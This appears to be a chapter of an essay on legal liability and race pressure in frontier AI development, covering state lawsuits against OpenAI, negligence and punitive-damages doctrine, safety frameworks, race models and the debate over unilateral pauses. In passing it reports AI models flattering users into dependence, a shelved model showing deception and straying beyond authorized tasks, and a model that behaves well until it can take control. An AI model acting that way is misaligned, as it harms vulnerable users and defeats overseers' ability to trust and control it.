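Florida became the first state to sue, in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits with many identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they weren't. The states also accuse it of moving from one model to the next without enough testing, and of using flattery to manipulate people into dependence. A state can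 generally prove that a company misled its customers without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the families' cases.

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people and wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Industry-wide policies are a structural remedy, and a reasonable one if competitors' chatbots have the same faults, but they don't address the charge that OpenAI misled its own customers.

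### The user, the model, the executives and the market

OpenAI's defense in *Raine* relies heavily on how Adam Raine felt before he used ChatGPT. If he would have died anyway, the chatbot was not a but-for cause of his death. But his history can't prove that, because his vulnerability may be the reason a different reply would have mattered. Although the final act was his own, an act by a distressed 16-year-old is a poor example of the free and informed choice that can count as a superseding cause.

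It is also hard to prove that the model's behavior caused the crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and some of them would have had a crisis whatever it wrote. Carrier's complaint alleges that ChatGPT answered Alice appropriately throughout 2024 and changed after later updates, which allows a rough comparison. But there were also changes in Alice's life, including a painful breakup in January 2025.

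The case against the executives depends on which decision is at issue. Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, so the decision to release it can't have contributed to his death, even though it is the best-documented mistake. Alice Carrier died in early July 2025, late enough for the decision to keep the flattering March version to have mattered. One of the replies her family's complaint cites to illustrate the change dates from April 21, three days before the April update began to reach users. The decision to launch in May 2024 came before both deaths, but the Carrier complaint weakens the link by conceding that GPT-4o's replies to Alice were appropriate for more than seven months.

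Competition explains some of the pressure on OpenAI but not all of its choices. Anthropic competed with OpenAI and still developed a test for flattery. The April update was bad for business, because OpenAI's most vocal users complained about it at once. Yet when GPT-5 flattered people less, other users complained, and the company let them choose a friendlier personality. So competition could push OpenAI toward more flattery or less, depending on which users it was afraid of losing.

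### Evidence that would show the rush mattered

To connect the hurried launch with a death, a plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI skipped a test for lack of time, that the test would have revealed the fault, and that OpenAI would have acted on the result in a way that protected the person who died.

| Test | Did OpenAI run it before release? | Would it have caught the fault? | Was time the obstacle? |
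|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks, May 2024 | Yes, in one week | No, it covered other dangers | No, the team says it finished |
| Long conversations about suicide, May 2024 | Hardly at all, the Raines allege, though outside testers held some longer conversations | Probably, since the safeguards later proved weaker in long conversations | Unknown |
| Month-long study of users' well-being | No, researchers ran one with 981 people that fall | Perhaps, since the heaviest users fared worst on average | Partly, since a month wouldn't fit into a launch week |
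| Flattery, April 2025 | No | Probably, since testers noticed something by hand | Probably not, since OpenAI had had years to develop one |

The second row is the most promising for the families. OpenAI's plans from early 2024 might show that staff proposed such a test and dropped it when the date moved, and messages from the same weeks might show whether Google was the reason for the change. If OpenAI has kept the original GPT-4o, experts could also run the test now. If the model failed, the families could argue that a few more weeks would have exposed the fault. If it passed, the trouble probably came with later updates, and the rush in May 2024 would explain very little.

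Even a failed test might not have changed what OpenAI did. Its fallback in 2024 was another version of GPT-4o, which could have had the same weakness. In April 2025 the company went ahead with a release despite a warning beforehand.

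## The T.J. Hooper: industry custom, competitive necessity and willful blindness

A company that rushed its safety tests may defend itself by saying that its competitors test no more than it does. An American court considered a similar defense in 1932, in a case about tugs without working radios.

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast two forecasts on March 8, and the evening one predicted "fresh to strong" winds. The masters heard neither, because the only radio receivers on board were their own and didn't work.

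Like most coastal tug companies, the tugs' owner didn't supply radios. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand rejected this common practice as a defense. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

The case was easier to decide than these words suggest. Hand found that tug companies had no settled custom about radios. One company supplied them, and Hand thought that was enough for a court to call the others "too slack". A good receiver was also cheap, and the evidence that a radio would have made a difference was unusually clear. Four other tows had sheltered at the breakwater that day, at least three of them after hearing the morning forecast or something like it, and the master of the *Montrose*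 testified that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening forecast. The families suing OpenAI do not yet have comparable evidence about what a longer test of GPT-4o would have changed.

American courts still treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. A federal appeals court said in 2013 that even formal industry standards don't settle whether a company was negligent. Courts have usually deferred more to custom in medicine. But in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession's standards didn't require it.

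Custom deserves the most respect where an industry has had time to learn from its accidents, but AI developers have had only a few years. Their practices also vary. OpenAI released its flattering update without the kind of test Anthropic already had, which put it in much the same position as a tug owner whose competitor already supplied radios.

### The Hand formula

Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions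 (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand concluded that the *Anna C* should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is more accurately defined as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose delaying a release would cost a developer $10 billion and cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The delay is then worth 0.001 × $100 trillion, or $100 billion. That is ten times its cost, so a developer that released on schedule would be negligent.

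A rival can change this result by reducing the benefit of delay. In the two-firm race, a rival with an 80 percent chance of stepping in left only 20 percent of the benefit of holding back. The delay would then be worth $20 billion, and the formula would still require it. The formula would stop requiring delay if less than 10 percent of the benefit remained. Adding a second rival to that race left 4 percent, or $4 billion, so one more reckless company could turn a negligent release into a reasonable one.

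The $10 billion is open to question too. If the developer's customers go to the rival, the rival gains much of what the developer loses. Society loses only what customers suffer by waiting or using a worse product. If that came to $2 billion, the formula would require the delay even when 5 percent of the benefit remained. Hand didn't say in his opinion whether a loss of business to a competitor belongs in B.

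It would also be hard to prove that a delay cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would make the delay worth $100 billion, rather than by 0.005, which would make it worth $5 billion. Expert witnesses could easily differ by that much. Hand used algebra only to make the idea clearer, and he didn't assign numbers to it even in a case about a barge.

### Should a rival's wrongdoing count?

The argument for considering a rival's likely release is that negligence law is supposed to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. If a rival really will release a similar system next month, a delay may cost billions and save hardly anyone. A court that ignored the rival would overestimate how much harm the developer could have prevented by waiting.

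Courts do take other people's likely carelessness into account. Hand required an attendant on the *Anna C* partly because wartime crews were moving barges around the harbor in a hurry and might be careless. Their haste made an attendant more useful, so it increased the owner's duty. But a reckless rival makes the developer's caution less useful, so taking the rival's recklessness into account would reduce the developer's duty.

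If both companies are sued, each could then defend its release by pointing out that the other was about to release. Both might win, although nobody would have been hurt if both had waited. The worse an industry behaved, the less care the law would require of any company in it. This is hard to reconcile with *The T.J. Hooper*, in which Hand said that even universal disregard of a precaution is no excuse for omitting it.

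A court would do better to ask how much risk the developer's own system created for the people it might injure, which in the example keeps the value of the delay at $100 billion. The court would also avoid relying on the developer's prediction of what its rival would have done, when the developer has an incentive to predict the worst. The case is harder when a developer releases a fairly safe system to keep a much more dangerous one off the market. The release may reduce the danger, and ignoring that would seem unfair if the developer had good evidence of it at the time. What the rival would have done might also matter again when the court considers causation.

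### Competitive necessity as a defense

The law has no general defense of competitive necessity. The necessity defense lets someone break a rule to avoid a greater and immediate harm, such as by damaging a dock to save a ship's crew, but losing customers doesn't normally qualify. Courts also make allowances for people who have to act in a sudden emergency they didn't create. An AI developer that has been racing for years would have trouble arguing that it was in one.

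Competition can still matter in a case indirectly, as part of the cost of a precaution or as an explanation of industry custom. But a company that is short of money or time owes the same care as one that isn't. If it can't afford to sell its product safely, courts generally expect it not to sell the product.

The U.S. Supreme Court heard a version of the argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to compete on price when seeking work, and argued that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous engineering. The Court answered that Congress had decided in favor of competition, and that anyone who thought it harmful should tell Congress. A cautious AI developer can't use competition as an excuse for a dangerous release, but if it agrees with its rivals to wait, it may have to defend the agreement under antitrust law.

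### Knowing about the danger

If a company actually knew about a danger, a jury may be able to add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate.

In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind, and it burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely disfigured. Tamura (1981), in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, called the Pinto "a rush project" in which styling came before engineering. Because of the styling, the fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with little space to absorb a crash. In Ford's own tests, the tank leaked at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made it safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour, about as fast as this collision or slightly faster. The test results reached the executives who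 approved production.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford argued on appeal that it had never meant to hurt anyone. Tamura replied that California law didn't require intent to injure. Conscious disregard was enough, meaning that a company knew its conduct would probably injure people and deliberately failed to prevent those injuries.

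The opinion criticized Ford for weighing human lives against profits, although Hand's formula seems to require companies to do the same. One difference is that Hand's formula counts the victims' losses in full, whereas the report Ford's managers discussed in 1971 dealt with what Ford could save by putting off repairs. Ford would probably have failed Hand's test too. The jury valued the injuries to Gray's family and Grimshaw at about $3.1 million, so at $15.30 per car the changes were worth making if they prevented one such accident for every 200,000 cars.

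*Grimshaw* fits some AI cases better than others. Tamura agreed with Ford that punitive damages require a probability of injury, not merely a possibility. With so many Pintos on the road, it was nearly certain that some would burn. But a catastrophe with a 0.1 percent chance of happening isn't probable in the ordinary sense, even if the expected harm is enormous. A developer that accepted such a risk could be clearly negligent under Hand's formula and still argue that it owed no punitive damages. California has since made them harder to win. According to Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages*, a plaintiff now needs clear and convincing evidence, a standard the *Grimshaw* court refused to apply.

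### Deciding not to find out

If knowledge makes a company's position worse, its lawyers may prefer that nobody run the test. Courts respond with the doctrine of willful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding a fact counts as knowing it.

The leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), is about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company called Pentalpha copied a fryer made by its competitor SEB. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent. The law required proof that Pentalpha knew its customers would be infringing a patent, and the Supreme Court held that willful blindness was enough. It set two requirements:

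1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Court said that these requirements go beyond recklessness and negligence. It rejected a lower court's looser standard, which required only proof that Pentalpha had been deliberately indifferent to a known risk.

An AI developer could decline to run a test for several reasons, and the law would probably describe them differently.

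| What the developer thinks and does | Likely description |
|---|---|
| Never considers a test that careful competitors run | Negligence |
| Thinks deception unlikely but possible, and skips the test to meet a launch date | Negligence or recklessness, depending on the danger |
| Thinks the model probably is deceptive, and cancels the test so that no report will exist | Willful blindness |
| Runs the test, finds deception and releases the model anyway | Knowledge |

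The executives in the grid case are closest to the second row. They were in a hurry, not afraid of what the safety team would find. To show willful blindness, the victims would need evidence that the executives thought the model was probably deceptive and wanted to avoid confirming it. It would help to have a message telling the team to stop writing things down, or evidence that the company had hired outside testers and, like Pentalpha, kept the most important fact from them.

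Willful blindness also requires deliberate action, and a developer that never plans a test may not have taken any. It might escape the doctrine altogether if it loses interest in testing before anyone forms a belief about what a test would show.

Willful blindness matters mainly where the law requires actual knowledge, as in many crimes. It matters little in an ordinary negligence case, because a company that should have run a test is liable whether or not it avoided the result on purpose. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court extended the doctrine to civil suits over one kind of patent infringement. Rantanen (2011) thought the decision might have "profound implications" well beyond patents, while Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, considered even this extension a new step. A family seeking punitive damages from an AI developer could argue that willful blindness amounts to the awareness that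 *Grimshaw* requires, but *Global-Tech* interpreted a federal patent statute, so a state court wouldn't have to follow it.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Most leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will look for in their models and the safeguards they will then apply. Some of these frameworks take competitors' behavior into account. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicated that they consider how much risk their models add beyond the risk from competitors' models. Under this approach, a company might lower its safeguards after a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones.

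OpenAI said this explicitly in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The clause may not last, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the whole framework.

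The clause is stricter than the executives' reasoning in the grid case because it applies only after a rival has released something, not when a company fears that a rival will. Two companies that both followed it couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since neither would go as low as the other. But if a company with no such policy released a dangerous system with hardly any safeguards, every company with a clause like OpenAI's could lower its own safeguards part of the way to that level, and each could say that its own change added little to the danger.

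Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

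Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some safeguards needed for more capable models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. The policy itself also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

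The argument is reasonable as a claim about consequences, and it resembles the calculation in which a rival's release leaves only 5 percent of the benefit of waiting. But a promise to pause is most useful when a rival is close, because that is when a company is most tempted to go on. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and others go ahead, hadn't yet arisen.

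The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps some commitments to delay the company's most capable models. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when a close competitor has poor safeguards, as in the grid case and AI 2027. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

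### Could these clauses become custom?

A developer with a clause like OpenAI's might argue in court that it followed industry custom. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, this would be evidence in its favor but not a complete defense. The evidence would be rather weak, because the court must decide what a careful company would do, and a custom of relaxing safeguards when a competitor does so shows what companies do under pressure.

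Victims could use the frameworks too. Anthropic says it built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, began using them in May 2025 "at reasonable costs", and saw some other companies adopt similar ones. A developer that now released an equally capable model without such filters would look much like the owner of the *Hooper*. The evidence is weaker for the more ambitious measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but doesn't promise to take alone, because a recommendation only shows that somebody thought a precaution was needed, whereas one tug company had actually supplied radios. Courts also have reason to be careful with such recommendations, since a company that expects them to be quoted against it may stop publishing them.

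Monitoring is another precaution that could become customary. According to Constantin, OpenAI introduced new monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, with a computing overhead of about 20 percent. That is a much heavier burden than carrying a radio, but once one large developer has accepted it, others will find it harder to argue that no developer could.

### What three states require

Some of this voluntary practice has become law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers.

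New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

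These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own promises, but SB 53 leaves the company to decide what to promise. A developer can write a clause about rivals into its framework, or change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Some companies also keep their legal commitments in a separate document. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations, and its older framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. The promises that matter most in a race may therefore be hard for a state to enforce.

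The fines are also small compared with the cost of waiting. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a developer that would lose $10 billion by delaying a release. The reports and audits may have more effect because they produce evidence. A company will find it harder to remain willfully blind if an auditor asks why it canceled a test, and victims might be able to use the auditor's findings in court.

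### When nobody can collect damages

All these forms of liability depend on somebody being able to pay. A developer can't lose more than it is worth, and if the catastrophe is bad enough there may be no courts to order it to pay. So the threat of a lawsuit is least likely to deter developers from taking the largest risks.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to deal with this. When an AI system causes a smaller accident through a fault that could have caused a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for the larger risk as well. In the earlier example, the release adds an expected loss of $100 billion that nobody could collect. If the same fault would probably cause about 100 smaller accidents first, an extra $1 billion in damages for each would make the developer pay for the full expected loss. But if the fault had only a 50 percent chance of causing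 a single smaller accident, the extra damages would have to be $200 billion.

The proposal works badly for a model that behaves well until it can take control, because there may be no smaller accidents first. It also conflicts with *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), in which the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Even the reduced punitive award in *Grimshaw*, about 1.4 times Grimshaw's compensation, was little more than one day of Ford's 1976 profits.

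Legislatures could instead require developers to buy insurance before they release a model. An insurer would want to see the safety team's report and would charge more for a suspect system, so the developer would pay for some of the risk in advance. But insurers can run out of money too, and they have no reason to charge for losses above the policy's limit. For nuclear power, US law combines insurance with a shared fund, to which every operator contributes after a serious accident at any plant. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to worry about how careful its rivals were, although the nuclear scheme also caps what the operators owe.

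When no one could pay for the losses, the only remedy left is to stop a dangerous release beforehand. Anthropic says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided whether each developer's case for safety was good enough. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on limits and show that their safeguards work before going past them, as well as its argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. If someone enforced such a rule on every developer, a rival could no longer release an untested system while another developer delayed, and the delay would again be worth the full $100 billion.

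## Does a race force the decision? A laboratory race and a shelved model

As long as nobody enforces a common rule, executives can say that a close rival forces them to release. Nobody can test this claim cleanly on real companies, because that would require repeating the same release without the rival. A laboratory game and some simple mathematics can at least show how such pressure might work.

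### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing one competitor. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. A game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

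Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe one got 0.6.

Unsafe choices could also lead to a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose unsafe in half the rounds ran a 30 percent risk. But only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was going to lose anyway did not risk one by choosing unsafe.

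In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 points each. If one of them chose unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize and, even in the 90 percent group, would have only a 10 percent chance of losing it. That player's expected earnings would be about 99 points. If both players in that group always chose unsafe, each could expect about 7 points.

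Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that people who liked gambles would choose the unsafe option more often. Neither prediction held. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, took more risks than the other two. So the players responded to the level of risk, but they hardly distinguished between 60 and 90 percent.

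The rival's behavior seemed to matter more. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by roughly a fifth to a quarter, depending on the version of the analysis, and the effect was statistically significant in only one version. A player who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival was, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe again when ahead.

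The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed. A regression they had planned in advance allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the rival's last move had a smaller effect, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

The game also can't isolate the effect of competition because, like the bank-hacking experiments, it had no version without a race for comparison. Players risked only their own few pounds, whereas a company that releases a suspect model endangers other people. That might make executives more careful than the players, or less careful because others would bear most of the harm.

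The results give little support to the idea that a race leaves competitors no choice. The rival's last move and the players' positions together explained less than half of the variation in players' choices. Players in the same situation often chose differently.

### What the mathematics implies

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system will cause no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety.

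A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2, for a payoff of roughly s − 0.2. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower will accept second place only if s(1 − e) is at least s − 0.2, so the leader will lose if it sets s above 0.2/e.

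With e at 1, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With e at 0.5, the chance is 60 percent. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be perfectly safe and still win. Against the same rival at the same distance, the leader may choose complete safety or very little, depending on how much the teams hate to lose.

Even when e is 1, the leader doesn't have to be reckless. If it took no risk, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 percent to about 20. The drop is this large because the follower would no longer have to hurry. The leader doesn't hold back because it places no value on a safe world in which its rival has won. In practice the follower might be careless anyway, but the model assumes that it judges the danger correctly and fears a disaster as much as the leader does.

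Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about one another can make teams less safe. Suppose e is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two teams that know nothing about either capability will each choose a safety level of 0.5. If both capabilities are public, the average gap between them is a third, so the average safety level is also a third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. Adding teams also raises the chance of disaster, which is 80 percent with five teams that know nothing about any team's capability.

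Although learning how far ahead a rival is may encourage haste, being able to see that it has stopped seems to make it easier to stop too. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a model in which two firms decide when to stop racing. If they can monitor each other precisely enough, the race always ends in finite time, but each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first has to gamble that its rival is rational and will quickly learn of the stop.

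In September 2026, the University of Chicago publicized further work of this kind in the Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a race can be dangerous, but only when the lead is small compared with the enmity.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved the model in September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. These general descriptions make it hard to tell how far short the model fell, or whether a less cautious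 company would have released it.

The executives in the grid case had similar evidence and a similar reason to hurry, and they went ahead. OpenAI's decision shows that a company in a close race doesn't have to release.

But waiting was probably easier for OpenAI than for many companies in a race. It had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so it already had a new model to sell. The Hugging Face attack had also become public in the summer, and another OpenAI model that strayed from its authorized tasks could have led to expensive lawsuits and driven away customers. OpenAI's commercial interests may therefore have favored caution. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that month, OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

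A company can also keep a suspect model off the market and still use it for research, as OpenBrain did with Agent-4.

### Calls for a common slowdown

Employees of AI companies have made some of the strongest statements about race pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

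Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger also thought Anthropic was trying its best, and stayed. The two faced the same competitors and held similar views of the danger, but made opposite decisions.

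Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the industry to slow down, and other technology executives supported the idea. President Trump called it a "hoax". In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

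Later that month, Axios published a report based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary, *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, some staff feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety. Others were confident that people could stay in control. The report is evidence of disagreement, but it doesn't establish how many employees hold each view, and worried employees may have been more willing to talk. Amodei has said that Anthropic won't speed up training or deployment until it is confident enough that its models are safe.

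A company gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down until somebody acts on the call. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Curi and colleagues, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. We can expect a company that really wants a common rule to support specific bills, including ones that would hurt its business.

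The pressure to deploy also comes from investors, not only from the rival lab. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and points out that the labs will have to earn a profit on their share. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations of trillions of dollars. An executive who says the lab can't stop because of a competitor may also mean that it can't stop because of its investors, which is a less sympathetic reason.

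### If we stop, someone worse will do it

A company may reply that none of this matters, because if it stopped, a more careless one would take its place. This reply could be a justification, meaning that releasing the model wasn't wrong. It could be an excuse, meaning that the release was wrong but the company should be blamed less, as people are when they act under a threat. Or it might only explain the decision, in the way that needing money explains a theft.

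The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such arguments in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and argues that an equally good scientist would take it if he didn't. Glover distinguished this argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In another example, a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice one missing bean, but they all lose their lunch, and Glover held each bandit responsible for a share of the harm.

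A developer who says that one more model hardly speeds up the race is making the bandit's argument. The scientist's argument is harder to answer, because if the replacement would do the same work, refusing the job seems to prevent no harm. Glover replied partly that such acts have side effects, since one person's refusal can influence what others do. For a leading AI company, these effects could be large. Publicly refusing to release a model and explaining why would give its rival's safety team a better argument and governments a reason to intervene. Restraint had little value in the two-firm race because the chance that the rival would step in was assumed to be fixed.

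In October 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write AI 2027, defended companies that keep developing AI despite worries about alignment. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), he coined the name "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA) for the view that these companies should stop even if nobody else does, and that their worried employees should resign. His first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to stay ahead of the others, then pause together for as long as their lead lasts. Under this plan, which he calls Plan C, a six-month lead would give them six months to study models on the brink of superintelligence before they had to release one. He argues that companies that stopped now would give up that opportunity.

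This is a better argument than "somebody else will do it anyway" because it includes a plan for what the leading company would do with its position. But a company that races to gain six months for safety has to use them for safety, when the temptation to continue will be greatest. In AI 2027's race ending, the committee had a two-month lead and didn't use it for safety.

The economist and blogger Nicholas Decker supports Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that careful companies can sustain monitoring and delays only if they have a lead and some market power, so if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so continuing looks much less dangerous to him than to Alexander's critics. The AI company Mechanize sponsored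 the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a global pause may well fail and that preparing for this is Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He also doubts that calls to stop do much damage to Plan C, and expects reasonable ones to help it on balance.

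The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving proposes that a leading lab stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if others don't follow. This would test the claim that someone worse will step in. If rivals slowed down, the claim would prove too pessimistic, and if they didn't, the lab would have lost only part of its lead. Irving also thinks a company can pause more easily on its own than under an agreement, because it can define the pause to fit its teams. The difficulty is deciding when to resume, since a lab that wants to resume will easily find signs that its rivals are cheating.

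Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Plan C amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalistic case for winning. In both, people who believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are "the good guys" conclude that they should build it faster. Their opponents can reason the same way, so Buterin thinks the argument makes the world worse when everyone relies on it. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that he also favors bargaining and has always put a mutual pause first. His reply answers the charge of aggression, but not the problem that nearly every lab considers itself the responsible one.

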